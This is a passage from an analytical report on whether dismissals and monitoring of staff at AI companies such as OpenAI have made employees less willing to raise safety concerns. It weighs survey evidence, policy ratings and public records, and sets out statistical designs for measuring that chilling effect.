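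An employer may have legal reasons not to discuss why it dismissed someone. OpenAI could still reduce the uncertainty without discussing the case by telling staff which information they may share with evaluators, through which channels and with whose approval. Korbak and colleagues asked for roughly this. A written rule would reassure staff more than a memo agreeing that openness is important.

The law gives such conversations little protection because SB 53 does not cover disclosures to METR. An engineer who takes a concern to the people best able to assess it may therefore have less legal protection than one who reports it to an official with no experience testing models.

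The reported phone checks could matter even more than the dismissals. If employees believe their employer may ask to see their personal phones as well as their work messages, they have fewer private ways to ask a friend at another organisation whether a test result is alarming.

The evidence that anyone has gone quiet is weak. The former employees who wrote the letter depended on what ex-colleagues told them, and they had an obvious interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. They are also unusually well placed to hear from frightened staff. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. This may be caution, because METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its work, but organisations also routinely decline to discuss another employer's staff.

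Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answers could be valuable, but a letter from individual members, unlike a committee's subpoena, cannot compel a company to reply.

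Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A researcher counting public statements would have missed these warnings because the employees raised them internally. Their colleagues could also have concluded that raising a concern was pointless.

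### Earlier cases

After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it was appropriate to publish. His complaint concerned editing and approval, which can suppress a paper without anyone threatening its author. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

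In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who led its product policy team, in January. She had opposed a planned feature that would let adults generate erotic content with ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

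In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, he claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok. The complaint contains only his side, and a court would have to hear xAI's reasons for the firing before anyone could treat it as retaliation.

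Such cases are hard to use as data because the employer almost always gives another reason for the dismissal, and sometimes that reason is true. A person can be right about a danger and also have broken a rule. Counting every dismissal of someone who had raised a concern would include some that were justified, while counting only those a court had ruled unlawful would miss people who settled or never sued. It is better to record each allegation, the employer's answer and any ruling separately than to combine them into one total.

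In a study of chilling, colleagues' beliefs about a dismissal may matter more than a court's later ruling on it. Even if a judge upholds the dismissal two years later, it could silence a team in the meantime. But researchers would have to ask the team whether they were afraid, ideally before the ruling, because team members' memories of this may change once they know who won.

### Asking the staff

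The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has designed a survey with Coventry University in Britain. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. Respondents can complete a five-minute core section, then a ten-minute one, and can also book an encrypted interview. AIWI plans to publish a report.

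The survey addresses several problems that make silence hard to measure. It can reach people who never told anyone about a concern, and its questions about barriers can in principle distinguish people who stayed silent out of fear from those who thought speaking up would be futile. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI recommends answering on a personal device and a private network, and Coventry's ethics board approved the questions.

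Anonymity makes it harder to know who is answering. AIWI recruits through entry points it considers verified, asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns of navigation. These checks should catch most outsiders, but not a manager who wants the company to look good or an angry employee who fills in the form twice. AIWI tells respondents that it will not compare or rank companies, which reduces the incentive to flatter or attack an employer. It also means the published report is unlikely to show whether staff at OpenAI became more cautious than staff elsewhere.

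AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The monitoring may be harmless, but the contradiction could deter the people the survey most needs to reach, such as an engineer who has just read about colleagues' phones.

A survey could badly misstate how often employees report concerns if those who spoke up and those who stayed silent respond at different rates. In a hypothetical company where 1,000 employees have a concern and 400 of them raise it, the true reporting rate is 40 percent. If 5 percent of those who spoke up and 10 percent of the 600 who stayed silent respond, 20 of the 80 respondents will have spoken up, and the apparent rate will be 25 percent. If frightened people avoid the survey and the response rates are reversed, 40 of the 70 respondents will have spoken up, and the apparent rate will be 57 percent.

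AIWI's public role may push the result in the first direction. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the commentary criticising OpenAI's dismissals with two others. Employees who agree with him have more reason to trust the survey, while contented employees may see it as a campaign. Coventry's involvement helps with the study's ethics but cannot correct for who responds. AIWI could reduce the problem by publishing how it recruited people, how many it approached by each route, and how answers differed between routes.

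In the initiative's case file, 16 of the 22 cases (73 percent) are anonymous, compared with the 57 percent of federal reporters who stayed unidentified in 2010. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives the AI figure a range of about 54 to 91 percent. The file also probably overrepresents people who want anonymity, since they have a particular reason to approach an organisation that offers it. It still suggests that a list of named AI whistleblowers would miss most of the people who come forward.

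### The 82 percent figure

In October 2026 the Movchan Agency reported that 82 percent of AI workers had stayed silent. This figure would show that four in five engineers at the leading developers are hiding a danger only if the respondents worked at those companies, had a safety concern, and told nobody about it.

"AI workers" can cover anyone from a researcher training the largest models to a marketing employee who uses a chatbot. The 82 percent may also include people who never had a concern, in which case many of them were silent because they had nothing to report.

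The definition of silence can change the figure even more. Among federal employees who had seen wrongdoing in 2010, 35 percent had told nobody, while more than 99 percent had not told the news media. A rate of 82 percent among AI workers would be more than twice the federal rate if silence means telling nobody, but it would mean that AI workers were unusually willing to talk to journalists if silence means not telling the news media.

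Even if a representative survey found that 82 percent of worried engineers had told nobody, it would not show a chilling effect of that size, since some would have kept quiet because they doubted their evidence or expected no response. The figure is a reason to run a better survey, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often people at AI companies report concerns.

### A year of open warnings

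Despite these signs of fear, far more AI employees spoke publicly in 2026 than before. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, staff at several developers published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that the signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total later reached 1,171, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Two years earlier, only 13 people had signed the Right to Warn letter, and the four current OpenAI employees among them all did so anonymously.

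The signatories of the 2024 letter criticised their employers' contracts and wanted the right to disclose risks, whereas those of the 2026 letter asked governments for help with a problem that several companies' leaders had also described in public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the 2026 letter. An engineer who signs the same statement as their company's chief scientist takes much less risk than one who tells a reporter that the company skipped a test.

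Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the statement made popular. This is unlikely to be why she was dismissed, because the chief scientist signed the statement.

The statement may have changed what staff thought was normal. John Schulman, who signed it and is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI developer, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who learns that 393 colleagues share a worry is less likely to fall into the spiral of silence, and no company can easily dismiss 394 people. Schauer's and Penney's accounts therefore both predict that people will sign a large petition more readily than write alone.

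In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and gave stark warnings about where AI was heading. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in had contributed to Coxon's decision and that the resignation drew lawmakers' attention. Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with some of what Coxon had said. In October Sofia Liguori publicly broke with Google DeepMind.

### How a surge and a chill can coexist

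The order of events explains much of the apparent contradiction. The statement came out in July and Coxon resigned in September, both before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers around 1 October. Speech from the summer cannot show whether staff became more afraid in the autumn, but it provides the baseline for measuring any change.

The summer's incidents also gave employees more to worry about, so warnings may have multiplied even if a smaller share of worried people spoke.

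A chill can cause some of the surge. In the hypothetical company with 1,000 staff, 100 are worried. In the first year, 40 of them raise concerns with managers or outside evaluators, and another two resign and go public. After a dismissal, 25 raise concerns while staying in their jobs, and eight resign and go public. Newspapers now report four times as many warnings, but the number of people who speak up has fallen from 42 to 33. The company has also lost people who might have persuaded it to fix the problem.

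A chilling effect inside companies would show up as a difference in how openly current and former employees speak. People who have resigned no longer risk dismissal, although they may still hold shares or be bound by a contract. A study would need to record whether each speaker was employed at the time, and ask people who leave whether they first tried to raise the matter internally. An increase in warnings from people who had given up on internal channels would be a bad sign, even if it led to better newspaper coverage.

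A rise in the number of senior staff who speak can also hide a fall among junior staff. Suppose 20 of the 100 worried people are senior and 80 are junior, and 40 percent of each group speaks, making eight senior and 32 junior speakers. If 16 senior and 24 junior staff speak a year later, the total is still 40, but the number of junior speakers has fallen by a quarter. Senior people are more likely to have savings, a public reputation and offers from competitors. Junior people run many of the tests, so they may be the first to see a problem.

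Visa holders who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country, a risk citizens don't face. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the main type for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A visa holder and a citizen may therefore face different consequences for raising the same concern, even if they think they are equally likely to be dismissed.

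This difference offers one of the better tests of fear. If staff are quiet because their concerns are mild or because nobody listens, citizens and visa holders should be about equally quiet. If they are quiet because they fear dismissal, visa holders should hold back more, and the gap should widen after a dismissal. A study could use the triple difference that Sockin and colleagues applied to state laws:

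effect = (change in the gap at OpenAI) − (change in the gap at other developers)

Suppose that before October, 40 percent of worried citizens and 34 percent of worried visa holders at OpenAI raise their concerns, a gap of 6 points. Afterwards the figures are 38 and 22 percent, so the gap has grown by 10 points to 16. If the gap at other developers grows from 6 to 9 points over the same period, the estimated effect is 10 − 3 = 7 points. If the dismissals also frightened visa holders elsewhere, this estimate is too low.

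The data for this test would have to come from companies or their staff. A company knows its employees' visa status and seniority and may know who used its reporting channels, but few employees would welcome an analysis that joined those records. A survey could ask the same questions anonymously, but a respondent who gives an employer, team, seniority level and visa type may be the only person who fits the description. If surveyors make every question optional, as AIWI does, the people who are easiest to identify, whose answers matter most, will probably skip these questions.

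Researchers could reduce the risk of identifying people by asking only whether losing the job would affect a respondent's right to live in the country, and by publishing results only for groups above a minimum size. Outside evaluators could also count how many employees of each developer contact them each month, without recording names. If fewer OpenAI employees made contact after October while the numbers from other developers held steady, that would support the claim in the researchers' letter more directly than public statements about AI risk could. The drop would not show whether the missing contacts were lawful requests for advice or the leaks that OpenAI meant to stop.

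## Could public records reveal suppression at an AI company?

Companies hold the best data on who uses their reporting channels, and outsiders can rarely get it. But anyone can count what employees at every AI developer sign, publish and tell reporters, without asking permission. Fear would lower some of these counts and raise others, and all of them also change for reasons unrelated to fear.

| Trace | What it would show | What else moves it |
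|---|---|---|
| Named and anonymous signatures on open letters | A larger anonymous share among serving staff suggests that they fear being identified | How contentious the letter is, whether organisers offer anonymity, whether senior colleagues sign |
| Public statements by serving staff | A fall suggests that staff are holding back | Incidents in the news, product launches, press rules, staff turnover |
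| Safety papers | A fall suggests that managers block papers or authors avoid awkward topics | Months of delay, hiring, commercial secrecy, who compiles the list |
| Joint papers with outside evaluators | A fall suggests that staff avoid evaluators | Whether the company grants access, evaluators' funding and workload |
| Anonymous quotations in the press | A larger anonymous share suggests that staff still talk but fear being named | Number of reporters covering AI, newspapers' rules on sources |
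| Testimony to legislators | If only former staff testify, serving staff may be afraid | How many hearings legislators hold and whom they invite |
| Retaliation complaints | A rise suggests more punishment, or more victims willing to complain | New laws, private arbitration, settlements, confidential filings |
| Resignation letters | A rise suggests that staff felt unable to speak while employed | Share vesting dates, competitors' offers, publicity for earlier letters |

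With so many possible signs, a researcher can attribute almost any pattern to fear after seeing the data. A rise in anonymous quotations could be read as staff being afraid to give their names, and a fall as staff being afraid to talk at all. Researchers therefore need to write down, before looking at the records, which changes would count as evidence of fear and which would count against it.

### Signatures, papers and departures

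The anonymous share of signatures is one of the better measures, because people who sign the same letter respond to the same words and the same organisers. If 30 percent of signatories at one company withhold their names and 10 percent do at another, the letter itself cannot explain the gap. But the share can fall when fear rises. Suppose 60 employees sign a letter by name and 40 sign anonymously. A year later, after a dismissal, 50 sign a similar letter by name, 20 sign anonymously, and 30 who would once have signed no longer dare to. The anonymous share has fallen from 40 to 29 percent.

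Safety papers are easier to count. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking project AI Lab Watch, listed the technical papers on extreme risks that companies published up to July 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, extended the list to the end of May 2026.

| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
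|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

OpenAI's two papers in 2023 are consistent with Kokotajlo's complaint of a chilling effect on publishing there, but also with a safety team that had not yet finished its projects. The rise to 12 in 2024 could mean that the company had become more willing to publish, or that reviewers let technical work through and held back papers with awkward conclusions. The list has no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, perhaps because they do little research of this kind rather than because they suppress it.

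The number of joint papers with evaluators depends on the company as well as its staff, because the company decides who may examine its unreleased models. After the October dismissals, OpenAI could publish more official reports with evaluators while its engineers stopped talking to them informally. The count of joint papers would then rise even though the conversations that produce early warnings had stopped.

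The number of known retaliation cases depends partly on where people work. The Future of Life Institute lists three recent cases at Google, two of which went to British employment tribunals, where hearings are normally public. A sales employee who had reported a manager's behaviour towards clients brought one of the two tribunal cases. The judge dismissed her claims, which had nothing to do with AI, but a simple tally would still count the case against Google. Regulators' decisions can be harder to trace. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the Securities and Exchange Commission acted on the complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers filed in July 2024. Milder punishments may never produce a complaint. One AI insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

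Resignation letters come in clusters. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within a week. Such a cluster may reflect a shared worry about the technology, or one letter prompting another, more than a new threat at either company. Researchers would also need to know how many people left without writing a letter. They could estimate this from professional networking profiles, though some people update theirs late or not at all.

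### What ratings of whistleblowing policies measure

Two organisations rate what AI companies promise employees who raise concerns. In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign to persuade six developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* page sets out three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, so outsiders can see whom it protects, who investigates and how long an answer should take. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how many were anonymous and how many of the people who reported later left. AIWI cautions that it rates only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 even if its figures showed that its whistleblowers were unhappy.

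When the campaign started, only OpenAI had published its policy. One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. AIWI was comfortable with its legal position and carried on, although Koch said the dispute had wasted time. Outsiders know about the letter only because AIWI chose to mention it, and they can't take it into account when rating any particular developer because they don't know which company sent it.

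Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing severe risks. Reports go to the officer in charge of that plan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026. AIWI quotes The Information's finding that the new version addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least in part, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral had still not published full policies by June 2026. No developer had reached Level 2, though some companies elsewhere have. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics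 on whistleblowing cases.

The Future of Life Institute also rates the content of the policies. Its staff scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. They sorted the items into five groups, averaged the scores in each group, and then averaged the five results.

| Group (number of items) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
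|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage (8) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations (5) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety (4) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The order of the top-ranked companies means little. Google scored 10 on each of the four AI safety items, but its score for that group of items is 9. Correcting this apparent error would raise Google's overall score to 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic.

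Google's score also relies on the company's own answers to the institute's survey, because Google has not published a full policy. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that placed Google in the bottom three. The two ratings compare Google with different companies, so both could be right, but an employee's impression of Google would depend heavily on which one they read.

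AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the index is not an independent check on AIWI's campaign. OpenAI had subpoenaed both the institute and Encode in 2025, and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the panel that grades the companies. The subpoenas do not seem to have hurt OpenAI's rating, which was second overall.

### Good policies and punished speech

Meta had the fourth-highest score, 4.7, and received full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation. It has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Transformer reports that at a public event in London, she gestured that her lips were sealed whenever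 the conversation approached Facebook. The Future of Life Institute concluded that this enforcement undermined Meta's otherwise reasonable policy.

Google scored 9 out of 10 for stating that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. A few months later, Google DeepMind staff found contract clauses banning them from ever criticising the company. Google had told the Future of Life Institute in an earlier survey that its clauses restricted only public disclosure and left staff free to report internally or to regulators. A policy can therefore score highly for protecting staff who report to regulators even if their contracts forbid them from criticising the company publicly.

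Scores on individual items can be more useful than the overall score. OpenAI scored 10 for explaining employees' rights to report to outside authorities but 0 for protecting people who report AI risks to dedicated external safety bodies. Four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in a dispute that the three say was largely about contact with such bodies. The 0 was a better guide than the overall 5.4 to where trouble might arise, though it did not show that anyone had kept quiet.

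**Knowledge of the policy.** In AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. Training earns a company points in the index, but if managers learn who takes it, it could deter the people who most need it.

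A good policy might even expose people to harm. AIWI reports that about 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their companies, but that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had done so. These groups are not directly comparable, but employers often learn who used an internal channel and may never learn who went straight to a regulator in confidence. If a highly rated policy persuades more staff to report internally and managers do not honour it, more of them may face retaliation.

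The Future of Life Institute assesses "reporting culture" separately from policy. Its standard for a good record includes a useful test, an anonymised survey in which at least 70 percent of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute also treats few public leaks as a good sign, reasoning that the company deals with problems internally, but frightened employees leak little too. Its index records no retaliation cases or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that employees there are content, that they are afraid, or that English-speaking researchers have not found the reports.

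### An event study of the October dismissals

The dismissals came close to the boundary between two quarters. A researcher could count public statements about safety by staff employed at the time, in the quarters before and after, and use difference-in-differences to compare the change at OpenAI with the change at other developers. The counts below are invented.

| Statements by serving staff | July–September | October–December | After ÷ before |
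|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Other companies | 20 | 22 | 1.10 |

Since the groups differ in size, it makes more sense to compare proportional changes than to subtract one count from another:

ratio of changes = (7 ÷ 12) ÷ (22 ÷ 20) = 0.583 ÷ 1.10 = 0.53

If OpenAI's count had grown by 10 percent like the others, its staff would have made 13.2 statements. They made 7, which is 47 percent fewer.

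To see how much of this could be chance, suppose that people decide to speak independently of one another. The natural logarithm of a count *n* then has a variance of roughly 1/*n*. The ratio combines four counts, so their variances add up, and the standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/7 + 1/12 + 1/22 + 1/20) = √0.322 = 0.567

The logarithm of 0.53 is −0.634. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side:

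−0.634 ± 1.96 × 0.567 = −1.746 to 0.477

Converting back from logarithms gives a range of about 0.17 to 1.6, where 1 means no effect. The data are therefore compatible with anything from an 83 percent fall to a 60 percent rise, including no change. Statements at OpenAI did fall by 47 percent relative to its competitors, but this estimate is too imprecise to establish whether the dismissals silenced anyone.

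Most of the uncertainty comes from OpenAI's own small counts. Even an unlimited number of comparison companies, which would remove the last two terms under the square root, would leave an interval of 0.21 to 1.35. With the original comparison group, OpenAI's count would have to drop from 12 to 3 for the interval to exclude 1. With four times as much data (counts of 48, 28, 80 and 88), the same 47 percent fall would give an interval of 0.30 to 0.92, which also excludes 1.

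Counting every social media post would produce larger numbers, but the posts would not be independent, because one engineer may write ten in an evening and colleagues reply to one another. If this doubled the variance of each count, the interval in the original example would widen to between 0.11 and 2.6. Counting each person once per quarter is better, with the number of posts they made reported separately.

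### Spillover and other events

The calculation treats the other companies as unaffected by the dismissals, which is unlikely in such a small industry. Suppose the other companies' staff would have made 28 statements in the autumn without the dismissals, but made only 22 because some became more cautious. The true ratio is then (7 ÷ 12) ÷ (28 ÷ 20) = 0.42, a fall of 58 percent, and the study has underestimated the effect.

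Spillover can also exaggerate the effect. If six of the 22 statements by people at other companies were protests about the dismissals, and none of OpenAI's seven were, removing the protests gives (7 ÷ 12) ÷ (16 ÷ 20) = 0.73, so the fall is now 27 percent. A researcher should count statements about the dismissals separately, because they show how people responded to this news, not how freely they discuss risks in general.

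The choice of baseline matters as much. The Hugging Face break-in probably gave OpenAI's staff more to discuss than usual that summer, so a return to normal would look like a chill. Penney's Wikipedia study had the same problem with the Boston Marathon bombing. If OpenAI's staff had averaged 8 statements a quarter over the previous year, and staff at other companies had averaged 19, the ratio would be (7 ÷ 8) ÷ (22 ÷ 19) = 0.76, an estimated fall of only 24 percent.

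Other events at OpenAI around the same time could have reduced public statements even if nobody had been dismissed. In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups as it prepared for a stock market listing, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). That may have left fewer people whose job included talking about such risks. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors. Lawyers commonly advise staff to say less during a lawsuit. The arrest of the alleged spy also gave managers a reason to tighten security.

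Anthropic's stock market listing, which the Associated Press reported took place on 19 November 2026, affects the comparison group. American securities rules restrict what a company may say around a share offering, and Anthropic's lawyers may ask employees to avoid public comment. This would lower the comparison count in the autumn and make the decline at OpenAI look smaller than it was. Later, employees who have sold shares may feel able to resign and speak out, which would raise the number of critical former staff even if the company treated dissent no differently.

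A researcher could drop Anthropic and repeat the calculation. If its staff made 9 of the 20 statements in the summer and 6 of the 22 in the autumn, the total for the other companies rose from 11 to 16. The ratio then falls to 0.40, with an interval of 0.12 to 1.3. The estimate changes a good deal, but the interval still includes 1, so the data cannot rule out the possibility of no effect.

In the list of safety papers, which uses real counts, the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. OpenAI's total fell from 12 in 2024 to 9 in 2025. That is a fall of 8 percent relative to Google DeepMind and 59 percent relative to Anthropic, whose output nearly doubled. Relative to the two combined, it is 43 percent, close to the result in the invented example about statements. Most of that 43 percent comes from Anthropic's growth, which is not evidence of fear at OpenAI.

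As another check, a researcher could calculate the change for each company in turn, as if it had been the one that dismissed staff. But with OpenAI and five competitors, OpenAI would show the largest fall one time in six by chance alone, so this test could never reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Studying several events would help more. If four dismissals at different companies were each followed by the pattern in the example, the pooled interval would be 0.30 to 0.92, provided the researcher chose the events before looking at what happened next.

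## How could chilling be tracked from year to year?

Public records contain only a few dozen statements a year, all from people who spoke. To learn about those who didn't, researchers would have to survey them, as the Merit Systems Protection Board has surveyed federal employees, but every year and with the same questions. AIWI's survey of staff at six AI companies is the closest existing effort, but it doesn't cover outside researchers or advocates.

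### Whom to ask and what to ask them

Insiders, outside researchers and advocates need separate samples because they face different threats. The insider sample should include contractors and people who left within the past two years, since worried staff are more likely to leave. Researchers could draw names from company profiles, paper bylines and staff pages, then invite people at random, which gives a known response rate, unlike an open link.

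The survey should run once a year, in the same month, and cover the previous 12 months. Its core could be seven questions:

1. Have you had a concern about the safety of an AI system, or the conduct of its developer, that you thought somebody should act on?
2. How serious was it, from 1 to 5?
3. Did you raise it with anybody who could act on it?
4. With whom, and did you soften it or leave anything out?
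5. What happened to the concern, and what happened to you?
6. If you did not raise it, why not?
7. If you had a serious safety concern tomorrow, would you raise it?

Question 4 can detect the kind of conformity Penney describes, in which people still speak but say less. The answer options for question 5 should include minor penalties, such as losing interesting work. In interviews for *Call on AI Companies*, AI employees suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. Question 6 should therefore offer both reasons, let people tick several, and then ask for the main one.

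Changes in a poll result are hard to interpret when one question covers several things at once. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of workers in the Movchan Agency's poll said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Someone who says no may have had no concern, may have raised one, or may have kept quiet for another reason. A worry about a chatbot's arithmetic also counts the same as a worry that a model could help build a weapon. If the figure fell to 70 percent next year, nobody could tell from it whether staff had become more willing to speak up or the products had become more accurate.

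### Fictional cases

Even well-written questions compare people who have different concerns. Researchers can hold the concern constant by giving everyone a short fictional case and changing one detail at random:

*Sam tests models at an AI company. The company promised to run a biological weapons test before every release, and Sam learns that it skipped the latest one. Last year a colleague reported a similar problem.*

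Half the respondents then read that the colleague is still on the team, and the other half read that the company dismissed the colleague two months later. Researchers can also vary whether managers fixed the earlier problem. All respondents are asked whether Sam would report the skipped test. The percentages of yes answers below are invented.

| | Colleague still on the team | Company dismissed the colleague |
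|---|---|---|
| Managers fixed the earlier problem | 72% | 54% |
| Managers did nothing | 55% | 41% |

The dismissal lowers the figure by 18 points in the top row and 14 in the bottom row, an average of 16. Inaction by managers lowers it by an average of 15, so fear and futility matter about equally here. The two are hard to separate with direct questions because a company that punishes people who report problems often ignores the problems too. Each person reads a randomly chosen version, so braver people should be equally common in each group.

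A third version, which leaves out what happened to the colleague, would be the most useful for tracking change. Respondents would have to guess the risk, probably from what they know of their own workplace. Suppose 65 percent expect Sam to report when the colleague kept the job, 45 percent when the company dismissed the colleague, and 60 percent when the case leaves this out. If only the last figure changed over the next year, falling to 50 percent, people would be reacting to a stated risk as they did before but assuming a greater risk when none is stated.

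Respondents can answer questions about hypothetical stories without having a concern of their own or admitting that they kept quiet. A list experiment also spares them that admission, but it needs far more people. People may overestimate how willing they would be to speak up, but this distorts comparisons between versions of a story less than it distorts single percentages, as in Penney's survey of internet users. The stories will also become dated as the technology changes, so researchers should introduce each new story a year before retiring an old one and use both during that year.

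### How many people the survey needs

Suppose the reporting rate falls from 60 to 50 percent between two years. The number of people with a concern that researchers need in each year is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p1*(1 − *p1*) + *p2*(1 − *p2*)] ÷ (*p1* − *p2*)²

where *p1* and *p2* are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the survey 80 percent power, which means that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The result is

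7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 = 384.2, or 385 people

If one respondent in five has had a concern, each wave needs 1,925 respondents. At the 33 percent response rate that FIRE achieved among academics, researchers would have to invite about 5,800 people.

The AI safety workforce is smaller than that. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated it at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy, or 1,100 in all. The estimates came from team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's published work. One commenter thought the technical figure might be 50 to 100 percent too low, but even doubling that figure brings the total to 1,700.

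If all 1,100 people answered, about 220 would have a concern, and the survey could reliably detect only a fall of 13 points or more. If half answered, the fall would have to be about 19 points, from 60 to 41 percent.

Researchers could widen the sample to include people outside safety teams, many of whom see problems. The 1,171 signatories of the July statement on pacing AI show that concern extends beyond the safety workforce. But general engineers may be less likely to have a relevant concern. If only one in ten does, researchers would need 3,850 respondents.

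Asking the same people every year would also help, because much of the variation between people would drop out of the comparison. For question 7, which everyone can answer, the survey would need about 190 people instead of 385 if the correlation between a person's answers in successive years were 0.5. Respondents could invent a code and enter it each year to link their answers, but some would forget it, and linked answers would make people easier to identify.

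The fictional cases need the fewest people, and those people need not have a concern of their own. Each year, 385 people would have to read the version that leaves out the colleague's fate to detect a fall from 60 to 50 percent. Each person could also read the other two versions, set in different stories. That sample is realistic for a workforce of 1,100, although it could measure the whole field but not individual companies.

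### Protecting the people who answer

The field growth analysis counted 15 full-time equivalents in technical safety research at OpenAI and five at Meta. Both counts are probably low, but if one in five of OpenAI's 15 had a concern, a table of their answers would cover only three people. The host should therefore publish nothing about groups smaller than a set minimum, such as ten.

A host that hides a small cell must also make sure readers can't work it out by subtraction. Suppose the host reports that 24 people across three companies stayed silent, and gives a figure of 10 for each of two companies. Readers can tell that the third had four. To prevent this, the host must also hide a second company's figure or the total.

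Imprecise estimates will limit what the host can publish before privacy does. With ten people who have a concern, the margin of error on the reporting rate is about 31 points either way. Getting it down to 10 points takes 96 such people, and few companies would have that many.

The host also has to protect the answers it does not publish. An unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign on whistleblowing policies, and OpenAI subpoenaed its critics' private communications. The safest approach is to keep little data that a lawyer could demand. One university could send out invitation codes and delete the list after each wave, while an institution in another country holds the answers and never sees the names, so that neither could identify a respondent on its own. The questionnaire should have no free-text boxes, because an employee might describe a trade secret in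 one, which would strengthen the company's legal complaint and might reveal the employee's identity.

Some people will still distrust the host, especially if a whistleblower group runs the survey or companies pay for it. The host could test whether this affects the results by sending half the invitations in the name of the university and half in the name of a partner nonprofit. If the two halves gave very different answers, the published figures should include both.

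### Keeping the number honest

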